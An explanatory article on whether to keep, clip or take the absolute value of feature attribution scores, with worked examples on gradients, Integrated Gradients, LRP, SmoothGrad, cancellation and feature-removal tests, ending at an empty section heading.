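# Signed and Unsigned Attribution Scores: Which Better Reflects What a Model Responds To

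## What an attribution score measures and what its sign means

A neural network uses a very large set of learned weights to compute an output from an input, such as a number for each class a photograph might belong to. Reading the weights does not explain why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. One approach to explaining this, feature attribution, gives each input feature (a pixel, an audio sample, a word, a column in a table) a single number, the attribution score, for its part in one output of the model. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the input, with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones.

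People use these scores as evidence. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant data and a developer who traces a wrong prediction to a feature the model should have ignored. Lenders in the United States must state their principal reasons for refusing a loan, and one bank has proposed a procedure that picks those reasons by attribution score. All these uses require the scores to be faithful, meaning that they agree with what the model does with the input.

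Most attribution methods produce scores with a plus or minus sign, and researchers disagree about whether to keep the sign, take the absolute value, or discard the negative scores. The choice changes which features rank highest, sometimes completely. Whether it is a good choice depends on what the score measures, which differs among the common methods.

### How the basic methods compute a score

The three-feature model f = 3a − 2b + 0.5c is enough to show the differences. For the input a = 1, b = 2, c = −4, its output is 3 − 4 − 2 = −3.

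The simplest score is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to one feature. It is the rate at which the output changes as that feature rises and the others are held fixed. Here the gradients are 3, −2 and 0.5. They are the same at every input because this model is linear, whereas a deep network's gradients change from input to input. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to image classifiers, took their absolute values and called the result a "saliency map". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, defines saliency in both a signed and an absolute form, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a paper's saliency scores are signed.

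Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature. With gradients of 3, −2 and 0.5 and feature values of 1, 2 and −4, the scores are 3, −4 and −2. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed the method in 2016 to make heat maps sharper.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds an explicit baseline: a reference input x′ that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

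IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between baseline and input, a property called completeness. The proof uses g(α), the output at point α on the line. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient at that point. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and the integral of each term in the sum is the score of one feature. In the example, with an all-zeros baseline, the gradient is constant along the line, so the scores are again 3, −4 and −2. They add up to −3, which is the change in output.

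Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works backwards through the network. The papers on LRP call the attribution score "relevance". The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the output itself. The calculation then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and connects to neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, it added zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

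Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output, apart from any share that goes to the network's bias terms. In the example, the output neuron's value is −3 and b contributed −4 to it, so b's score is (−4 / −3) × −3 = −4. The division becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so a variant called the ε-rule adds a small constant to it. Another variant, the γ-rule, amplifies the positive terms, so the balance of positive and negative scores in an LRP map depends partly on which rule the researcher picked.

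These methods are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that LRP with the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient × input when the network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. They also proved that on a linear model, gradient × input, ε-rule LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline give the same scores. The gradient alone does not match them, because it measures the output's sensitivity to each input rather than each input's contribution to the output.

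### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity is how strongly the output responds, in either direction, when a feature changes. The size of the gradient measures this for small changes around the actual input. Contribution is how much a feature's actual value raises or lowers the output compared with its baseline value.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Contribution (zero baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
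| a | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| c | −4 | 0.5 | −2 |

Ranked by gradient size, a comes first and b second. Ranked by contribution size, b comes above a, because its value is twice as large, which more than offsets its smaller weight. Both rankings are correct, since gradient and contribution are different quantities.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment returns nearly ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. But if an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000. The investor would use the gradients to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to explain where the $115,000 came from.

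A feature's gradient and its contribution can differ much more in a nonlinear model. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The feature raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, close to the function's limit of 1. But the curve has flattened by x = 1, where its gradient is only about 0.034. Gradient × input is also 0.034, so multiplying a gradient by the input does not by itself give the contribution. Integrated Gradients returns the full 0.993 because it includes the gradients along the steep part of the curve near the baseline.

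Contribution also has a weakness, because it depends on the baseline. If the baseline for b were 3 instead of 0, b's contribution would be −2 × (2 − 3) = +2, so its sign would flip even though the model and the input had not changed. This also happens in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline could disagree on the sign of most features. Sarpong and Commey do not consider this a fault as long as the researcher states the baseline, because the two sets of scores compare the input with different baselines.

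### What a minus sign means

In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) describe a positive score as evidence that supports the output and a negative score as evidence that contradicts it. They point out that "supports" has two meanings. A negative gradient means that raising the feature slightly would lower the output, while a negative contribution means that the feature's difference from the baseline has lowered it.

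Readers can easily confuse the sign of a feature's gradient with the sign of its contribution. Feature c has a gradient of +0.5 and a contribution of −2. Raising c raises the output, but its current value of −4 is below the baseline of zero, so it lowers the output. For gradient × input, the two signs agree when the feature's value is positive and are opposite when it is negative. Pixel brightness, measured upwards from black, is never negative, so the distinction rarely causes confusion there. A sound wave or an EEG trace (a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp) crosses zero many times a second, and if the gradient is steady, the contribution changes sign at every crossing.

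So a feature's negative contribution doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower that feature to increase the output. In the example, b and c both have negative contributions, but to increase the output one would have to lower b and raise c. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that interpret a score as the change in the prediction per unit of increase in the feature. Under that interpretation, raising c by one unit would lower the output by 2, but the output actually rises by 0.5.

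Ancona and colleagues tested whether the signs computed for real networks are accurate by drawing a hundred random subsets of features per input, replacing each subset with zeros, and comparing the drop in output with the sum of the subset's scores. They repeated this for a thousand inputs per dataset and for subsets of many sizes. The correlation came close to 1 for at least some subset sizes, so they concluded that inputs do contain negative evidence and that signed scores can identify it correctly. But on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign. The definitions above are exact, but the sign computed for a large network is an estimate and may be inaccurate.

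### Three ways to read negative scores

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) describes three ways to treat negative scores. The first leaves them unchanged, so they rank below zero and all positive scores. The second sets them to zero, on the view that only evidence for the class matters. The third takes their absolute value, on the view that a feature that is evidence against a class still helps distinguish the classes.

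Applied to the example, from highest score to lowest, the three readings give these orders:

| Reading | Order by gradient | Order by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| As they stand | a, c, b | a, c, b |
| Cutoff | a, c, b | a, then b and c tied at zero |
| Absolute value | a, b, c | b, a, c |

Feature b has the largest contribution of the three in magnitude, so it ranks first by absolute value. It ranks last by signed contribution and ties with c for last under the cutoff. Ranking b last is reasonable for someone who wants to know what pushed the output up, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the model responds to.

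The three readings also give different results in experiments. Schwenke and Atzmueller trained networks on small logical puzzles, built from AND, OR and XOR, with some inputs irrelevant to the answer. For each of 14 attribution methods, they looked for the reading that least often ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one. Seven methods did best with the scores as they stand, four with the cutoff and three with the absolute value. The seven include attention weights and Grad-CAM, a method that draws a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Neither produces negative values in its usual form, so all three readings give them the same scores, and the count of seven overstates the advantage of using scores as they stand. Integrated Gradients did best with absolute values and DeepLIFT, a faster method that also measures contribution against a baseline, did best with the cutoff. This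 is puzzling because Ancona and colleagues had found the scores of the two methods to be very highly correlated on most of their tasks. A method's definition does not seem to settle how to read its negative scores.

### Removing features in two orders

Nobody knows the true attribution scores for a real network, so researchers test a ranking by removing features in ranked order. They remove them one at a time or in small groups and record the output or accuracy after each step. Removing a feature means replacing it according to a rule called the masking operator, which may insert zeros, a blurred copy or another substitute. The resulting inputs can be unlike anything in the training data, and this mismatch may cause part of any drop in output or accuracy.

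Removal can start from either end of the ranking. Most relevant first (MoRF) starts with the highest score, and the output should fall quickly if the ranking is good. Least relevant first (LeRF) starts with the lowest score, and a good ranking should keep the output from falling for as long as possible. Researchers often summarise each curve by the area under it, or the pair by the area between them. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method for images, reports both directions. It treats a fast fall under MoRF as evidence that high-ranked regions matter to the model, and a slow fall under LeRF as evidence that low-ranked regions carry no information.

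That second inference needs care when scores have signs. Take the signed contributions in the example and replace features with zero. Removing the most relevant features first means removing a, then c, then b, and the output goes from −3 to −6, then −4, then 0. Removing the least relevant first means removing b, then c, then a, and the output goes from −3 to 1, then 3, then 0. In the second case the output stays above its starting value throughout, even though removing b changes it by 4, more than removing any other feature would. An output that doesn't fall may mean that the removed feature had no effect, or that it had a large negative contribution.

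Removal tests also favour contributions over gradients. Iselborn and colleagues ran one on linear models of credit records and skin-lesion images, where the gradient correctly describes the model's local behaviour. The test rated the gradient only marginally better than random scores. Feature c shows why. Its positive gradient correctly predicts that the output rises with c, and replacing −4 with 0 raises the output by 2. But a standard removal test counts a positive score as correct only if removing the feature lowers the output, so it marks the gradient as wrong. Iselborn and colleagues correct for this by accounting for the sign of the score and the direction in which the replacement moved the feature.

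Infidelity is another test, which uses the scores to predict how the output will change under many small perturbations and measures the squared error of those predictions. Shanklin and colleagues compared it with two tests based only on the top-ranked features. One deletes those features, and the other deletes all the rest. They proved that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

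### Logits and probabilities

An attribution score always refers to one output, and a classifier has at least two outputs per class that it could refer to, the logit and the probability. The network first computes the logit zᵢ, a raw number for each class i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Unlike a logit, a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes, so a feature can raise it by lowering another class's logit.

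Attribution scores depend heavily on which measure of the model's output they explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) scored how much each word of a prompt contributed to the next token a language model produced, using the token's logit, probability and log-probability in turn and keeping everything else fixed. The rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability. The gradient of the log-probability equals the gradient of the token's logit minus a weighted average of the logit gradients of all candidate tokens, including the token itself. Subtracting this average can change a score's sign as well as its rank.

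There are arguments for both outputs. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favors probabilities because their gradients capture the effect of the input on a class in a single number. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) warns that adding the same amount to every logit can change the logits' gradients while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the example's f is the logit of one class and the only other class has a logit of 0. Adding 2b to both changes the first logit to 3a + 0.5c, which gives b a score of zero, although the probabilities depend on b exactly as they did before. Logits, however, make the attribution task simpler for networks built from piecewise linear parts, and Iselborn and colleagues give this as their reason for computing scores on logits. They then evaluated the scores on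 probabilities, and describe this as common practice.

A single study can also treat the sign in different ways. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of Integrated Gradients for images, ranks pixels by absolute score in its removal and insertion tests and measures the change in class probability. For infidelity, it uses the original signed scores and the class logit. Each choice suits its test, since infidelity measures how well the scores predict changes in the output, including their direction. But the two tests evaluate different versions of the scores against different model outputs. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attribution studies includes reporting which output was explained and whether the scores are shown as signed, absolute or clipped.

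## How positive and negative scores cancel when they are added

An attribution score usually combines several values. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, and other methods average over noisy copies of the input. Researchers then add up the scores of neighbouring pixels or average them over a dataset. Positive and negative values can cancel at any of these steps, so a feature with large effects in both directions can end up with a score near zero.

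Positive and negative scores cancel if they are added before the absolute value is taken. For example, +3 and −3 give 0 in that order, but 6 if the absolute values are taken first. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, and the two are equal only if no terms have opposite signs. Taking the absolute value after adding therefore cannot undo cancellation, and can only move features with a strongly negative total up the ranking.

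### Along an integration path

The function f(x) = x(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/4 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its gradient, 1 − 2x, is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second. For the input 1 and the baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives

∫₀¹ (1 − 2x) dx = 1/4 − 1/4 = 0

The absolute value of this result is still 0. Taking the absolute value inside the integral gives

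∫₀¹ |1 − 2x| dx = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

This is the total distance the output travels, 1/4 up and 1/4 down.

Moving the absolute value inside the integral doesn't always prevent cancellation. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the partial derivatives are 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂). Both are zero everywhere on the straight line between baseline and input, because x₁ equals x₂ there. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both features 0, and so does the integral of the gradient's absolute value. The terms 2x₁ and −2x₂ cancel inside the gradient, before the absolute value is taken. The output still depends on both features, since changing either one from 1 to 0 while the other stays at 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

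Each feature's effect shows up only on a different path, where the features change one at a time. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, the output rises to 1 and then falls back to 0, so x₁ scores +1 and x₂ scores −1. If x₂ goes first, the signs swap. Averaging the signed scores over the two orders again gives 0 for both features. Getting 1 for each requires taking the absolute value on each path before averaging.

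### When zero is the right answer

Both zeros are correct if the scores are meant to measure contribution. In the first example, f(0) and f(1) are equal, so a score of 1/2 violates completeness. That score also depends on how the model behaves at inputs between the baseline and the actual input. For a photograph and a black baseline, these are darkened copies of the photograph, which may not resemble anything in the training data.

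In the second example, two reasonable requirements together force both scores to be zero. The first is that interchangeable features get equal scores. The features x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable because swapping them leaves the function unchanged and they have the same value and the same baseline. The second is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to 0. The path that raises x₁ first violates the first requirement, and taking absolute values violates the second.

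A contribution of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. Reporting the integral of the gradient's size next to the net score would reveal the feature's effect in x(1 − x), where the integral is 1/2 and the net score is 0, but not in (x₁ − x₂)², where both are 0.

### Over noisy copies of an input

A deep network's gradient can change erratically between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradients for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. The gradients keep their signs when averaged, so those with opposite signs cancel. SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues tested in 2019, squares each gradient before averaging.

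Suppose that over four noisy copies of an input, feature A has gradients 1, 1, 1 and 1, and feature B has 2, −2, 2 and −2. SmoothGrad scores A at 1 and B at 0, and taking the absolute value of the averages doesn't change either score. SmoothGrad-Squared scores A at 1 and B at 4, which reverses the ranking.

A SmoothGrad-Squared score is the mean of the squared gradients, which equals the square of the SmoothGrad score plus the variance of the gradients. This variance may be large because the model responds strongly to B in a direction that depends on the exact input, or because of the erratic variation that SmoothGrad was designed to remove. SmoothGrad-Squared counts both, so a high score is weaker evidence of a meaningful response than it looks.

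The variant that squares gradients before averaging them works well on the function (x₁ − x₂)². If noise ε₁ and ε₂ is added to a copy of the input (1, 1), the gradient with respect to x₁ is 2(ε₁ − ε₂). When the noise is independent with mean zero and variance σ², this gradient averages to 0, but its square averages to 8σ². The noise moves the copies off the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient is zero, and squaring stops their gradients from cancelling.

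### Integrated Gradients on a Swin transformer

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, use (x₁ − x₂)² to explain a failure of Integrated Gradients on a real network. They fine-tuned two image classifiers, ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and Swin (a transformer), on pictures with some pixels removed. They then compared accuracy when the top-ranked pixels were kept with accuracy when those pixels were removed. A method's result is the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better.

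| Method | ResNet50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet50 but barely better than a random ranking on Swin. The smoothed version, which adds noise to the points along the path, did equally well on both models. Cai and colleagues suggest that interactions between features cancel on the straight path, as in (x₁ − x₂)², and that the noise helps by sampling points from many other paths.

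The function (x₁ − x₂)² shows how Integrated Gradients can miss a feature, but not why smoothing would find it. Because the function is quadratic, averaging its signed gradients over noise with mean zero gives exactly the gradient at the original point. The smoothed version would therefore still average to zero unless it took absolute values or squares before averaging.

Cai and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, gradient saturation. If the output barely changes over a long stretch of the path, most of the evenly spaced points fall there and their gradients dominate the average. Integrated Gradients would then be little better than a single gradient multiplied by the input, and the two methods do have similar results on Swin, 3.31 and 2.14. Gradient noise is a third possible explanation, since SmoothGrad, which has no integration path, beats the unsmoothed gradient on Swin by more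 than 19 points. The Swin result is therefore weak evidence for cancellation.

### Path methods that drop the gradient's sign

Some path methods discard the sign of each feature's gradient at every step but keep the sign of the change in output. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, start from the observation that any step along the path has two parts, one in the direction of the gradient and one at right angles to it. The second part leaves the output unchanged, so they treat the scores it produces as noise. Their method takes the change in output over a step, d, and divides it among the features in proportion to their squared gradients:

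score added to feature i = d × gᵢ² / Σₖ gₖ²

Squares are never negative, so within one step every feature's score has the same sign as d. The shares add up to 1, which preserves completeness.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) changes only the shares. Its method, ERIG, passes the squared gradients through a softmax, so feature i gets the share exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σₖ exp(gₖ²/τ). A higher temperature τ makes the shares more even, and the paper mostly uses τ = 3.

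In the linear model from the previous section, f = 3a − 2b + 0.5c, moving from an all-zeros baseline to a = 1, b = 2, c = −4 changes the output by −3.

| Feature | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | IDGI | ERIG (τ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | −2.04 | −2.41 |
| b | −2 | −4 | −0.91 | −0.46 |
| c | 0.5 | −2 | −0.06 | −0.13 |

Feature a raised the output by 3, but both newer methods give it the most negative score. They rank the features by the size of the gradient and take the sign of the scores from the overall change in output. The scores are closer to measures of sensitivity than of contribution, and anyone who read them as contributions would wrongly conclude that feature a lowered the output.

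Neither IDGI nor ERIG removes cancellation altogether. Yang and colleagues' guarantee that a feature's scores from different steps won't cancel holds only if the output rises along the whole path or falls along the whole path. For x(1 − x), the single feature receives the whole change at every step. These changes total +1/4 while the output rises and −1/4 while it falls, so both methods return 0. For (x₁ − x₂)², the output never changes on the straight path, so there is no change to divide between the features. Unlike IDGI, ERIG also gives part of the change to features the model ignores, because a softmax share is never exactly zero.

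On ImageNet photographs, Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with five other methods on six networks, using three tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores. ERIG came first in 9 of the 18 comparisons, IDGI in 8 and Integrated Gradients in 1. ERIG's average lead was 0.44%, and the spread of its results across images overlapped heavily with the strongest competitor's. Its advantage was much larger in locating the object in the picture, where it beat the next-best method by about 28% on average. Its scores were also about 55 times as stable under small changes to the input. However, Myana and colleagues warn that stability and low noise do not guarantee faithfulness. A map that gave every pixel the same score would also be very stable, but it would explain nothing.

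In an appendix, Myana and colleagues put the gradient's sign back by multiplying each feature's share by the sign of its gradient, leaving everything else the same. The signed version located objects better on all six networks by one measure, the overlap between the map and the object's outline, which rose from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25. But it did worse on all 18 pixel tests and was less stable everywhere. Their explanation is that gradients on the object tend to keep the same sign along the path, while gradients on the background alternate and cancel. Cancellation therefore clears the background from the map, including pixels the model does respond to.

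This is the most direct comparison of the two treatments, since only the sign differs, but it doesn't test signed contributions. A feature's contribution in one step has the sign of its gradient times the direction the feature moved, whereas the signed version uses the sign of the gradient times the sign of the output change. In the linear example, the signed version would still score *a* as negative. The pixel tests also rank signed scores from highest to lowest, so a strongly negative pixel counts as the least important, which may account for part of the loss.

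### Over channels, pixels and time windows

A colour image has three scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, which most heat maps combine into one. If the contributions are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they add up to 0, which is the pixel's net contribution. Taking the absolute value after adding still gives 0. Adding the absolute values instead gives 0.8, which indicates that the channels matter individually, for instance because the model compares red with green.

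Researchers face the same choice when they combine pixels into regions or audio samples into time windows. A signed sum of contributions estimates how much the output would drop without the whole group, as in Ancona and colleagues' test. A sum of absolute values doesn't estimate that drop, and it tends to grow with the number of features in the group. Large regions then look important because they are large, unless researchers divide each sum by the region's size.

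With waves, the result also depends on whether one adds gradients or contributions. Suppose a model detects a tone by multiplying four successive samples by the weights 0, 1, 0 and −1 and adding the products, and the sound contains exactly that pattern. The gradients are the weights, which add up to 0 over the window, so summing them would hide the tone. The contributions are the products, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. If the sound arrived half a cycle later, the contributions would add up to −2, and taking the absolute value of that sum would be enough to show that the window matters.

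### Over a dataset

Positive and negative scores also cancel when they are averaged over many inputs. A feature that adds 2 to the output for half the inputs and subtracts 2 for the other half has an average contribution of 0, although it changes the output by 2 for every input.

Researchers who attribute a language model's behaviour to its internal components have also had to deal with cancellation. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching avoids those runs by estimating the effect as the change in activation multiplied by the gradient, which is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline.

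Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts. They measure how much would otherwise be lost with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Effects of +3 and −1 give a ratio of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Kramár and colleagues found frequent cancellation on 120 pairs of prompts in which the model must work out which of two people receives a drink. They did not measure how much their order of operations improved the results.

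Kramár and colleagues average the sizes of the estimated effects, even though they want to estimate the absolute value of the average effect, in which positive and negative effects cancel. Their method can therefore overrate a component whose effects offset each other. They can tolerate this because they use the estimates only to decide which components to test properly with activation patching. Correcting an overrated component takes little extra computation, whereas a component that is wrongly rated low may never get tested.

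### Between routes inside a network

Positive and negative effects can also cancel within a single prompt. A component may affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers, and its total effect is the sum of the two. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gets −9.9, and the estimated total falls to 0.1. This 10% error makes the component look a tenth as important as it is, and taking the absolute value of the total does not correct it.

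To keep effects along different routes from cancelling, Kramár and colleagues' method, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes an estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the absolute values of those estimates. This needs one extra backward pass per layer. On single prompts, GradDrop recovered some of the neurons whose effects had been most underestimated. It helped less on averages over many prompts, because near-exact cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts.

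Cancellation can also occur inside the gradient of a single operation, as it does in (x₁ − x₂)². A transformer's attention mechanism uses a softmax to turn raw scores into weights that add up to 1, so raising one position's weight lowers the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of the output z with respect to raw score aⱼ:

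∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here sⱼ is the attention weight on position j and gⱼ is the output's gradient with respect to that weight. If positions j and k each have a weight of 0.5 and carry the same information, gⱼ equals gₖ and the gradient through the softmax is zero, because the gain from attending more to one position exactly offsets the loss from attending less to the other. Taking an absolute value doesn't help here either, since the gradient is already zero. Edin and colleagues instead change the gradient calculation, recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature so that positions with different information enter the sum.

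### How many components make up a prediction

In these studies, cancellation has its largest effect on a count of components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) wrote the logit of a language model's predicted token as a sum of contributions from the model's neurons and attention channels. The number of components that make up 90% of the total depends on which total one uses.

A model with 192 components might have one that contributes 6, one that contributes 3, a hundred that contribute 0.1 each and ninety that contribute −0.1 each. The positive contributions add up to 19 and the negative ones to −9, so the net total is 10 and the absolute values add up to 28. The two largest components supply 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% takes 83 components for the positive total and 164 for the absolute total. Oskin's figures are medians over 115 predictions from a model with the GPT-2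 small architecture and 46,080 components.

| Total | Imagined model | Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 2 | 53 |
| Positive only | 83 | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 164 | 23,971 |

The ranking and the predictions come from the same contributions in every row, but the count still varies by a factor of 452. In this model, the contributions against the predicted token were typically twenty times as large as the net total. Across all eighteen models Oskin studied, the median ratio was seven.

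Oskin argues that the net total is the right measure, because the opposing contributions are spread thinly over the whole model and mostly reflect housekeeping between layers. He supports this with interventions in which removing a median of 13 top contributors changed the prediction, while removing the same number at random rarely did. He also looked for groups of components dedicated to suppressing a particular rival token and found none. Losing tokens had a positive net total in at least 95% of the cases he compared, and lost because the winner's total was higher.

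The net count leaves out all ninety negative components in the imagined model, but removing them would raise the output from 10 to 19, so the output depends heavily on them as a group. Oskin's search also found sets of about eight components that could reproduce a prediction with everything else at that position set to zero. The eight components with the largest contributions did this for only 7% of predictions, so a short list of top contributors may leave out components that the prediction needs.

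### Signed and absolute rankings of circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) evaluates circuits with two metrics based on faithfulness, which measures how strongly the circuit favours the correct answer on a scale where 0 is a model with every component disabled and 1 is the full model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), used for signed rankings, is the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD), used for absolute rankings, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better.

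To build circuits for CPR, Mueller and colleagues add the connections with the highest signed scores, which support the correct answer. For CMD, they add those with the highest absolute scores, because reproducing the full model also requires the parts that work against the correct answer. They applied both rankings to one set of scores for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a task about names. The signed ranking gave a CPR of 3.20, meaning the circuits favoured the correct answer about three times as strongly as the full model did, because they left out the parts that work against that answer. The absolute ranking gave a CMD of 0.04, meaning the circuits' behaviour was very close to the full model's.

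Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that ranking connections by absolute score can select too many negative ones and make the circuit less faithful. They tried filling part of the circuit with the top positive connections and the rest by absolute score. On validation data, this improved CMD in three of six combinations of model and task and worsened it in the other three.

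They also found that some signs are unstable. When they recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 on the name task had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. For Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests that removing such connections may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues' comparisons only partly support this. Filtering out connections without a clear sign improved CPR in all six combinations but worsened CMD in four, and for Qwen on the name task CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The filter also removes connections whose scores are merely small, so unstable signs may not explain the whole loss.

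## How the sign changes the result of a feature-removal test

Positive and negative effects can also cancel when researchers test a ranking by removing several features at once, because the test measures only the combined effect. If one feature was raising the output and another was lowering it, removing both may barely change the output, and a correct ranking can score worse than a poor one.

### A correct ranking that does badly

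Suppose a model adds the contributions of four features, +6, −5, +2 and +2, to get an output of 5. Removing a feature subtracts its contribution from the sum without changing the others, so the true scores are known.

Suppose four features contribute +6, −5, +2 and +2 to a model's output, for a total of 5. Removing the two largest contributions by size, +6 and −5, only changes the output from 5 to 4, because they nearly cancel. Removing the two contributions of +2 changes it from 5 to 1. The two weakest features therefore score higher than the two strongest in a test that compares the output before and after removal.

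The result reverses if the test removes the features one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes. Removing the +6 feature takes the output from 5 to −1, a change of 6. Removing the −5 feature then takes it from −1 to 4, a change of 5, for a total of 11. Removing the two small features gives a total of 4.

| Features removed | Output afterwards | Change from the start | Sum of step-by-step changes |
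|---|---|---|---|
| +6 and −5 (largest by size) | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| +6 and +2 (highest signed scores) | −3 | 8 | 8 |
| +2 and +2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A signed ranking, which removes the feature scored +6 and one of those scored +2, does best on the before-and-after comparison, while a ranking by absolute value does best on the step-by-step sum. All the scores are exact, so whether keeping the sign appears to help depends only on the choice of test.

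### The bias towards scores of one sign

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this effect has distorted research on time series, such as medical records and sensor readings. A common kind of test there removes the K top-ranked points together and measures

Δŷ = |F_ŷ(x) − F_ŷ(x↑_K)|

Here F_ŷ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and x↑_K is the input without its K top-ranked points. The formula takes the absolute value only after all K points are removed, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Jang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented rankings. One orders the points perfectly but mixes positive and negative effects, while the other orders them poorly but has top points that all push the output the same way. After 50 removals, the poor ranking has the larger Δŷ.

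They say this "sign-aligning bias" rewards methods whose top-ranked points affect the output in the same direction. They warn that setting Integrated Gradients' negative scores to zero can be enough to produce record results on such tests.

Their replacement, Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD), removes points one at a time, starting with the highest absolute score:

CPD(x) = Σ ‖F(x↑_k) − F(x↑_(k+1))‖₁, summed from k = 0 to K − 1

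F is now the full list of class probabilities, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. A higher CPD is better. Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the features with the lowest absolute scores first, so a lower value is better. CPD and CPP correspond to removing the most relevant and the least relevant features first, except that changes in opposite directions no longer cancel.

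### Opposite results on hospital records

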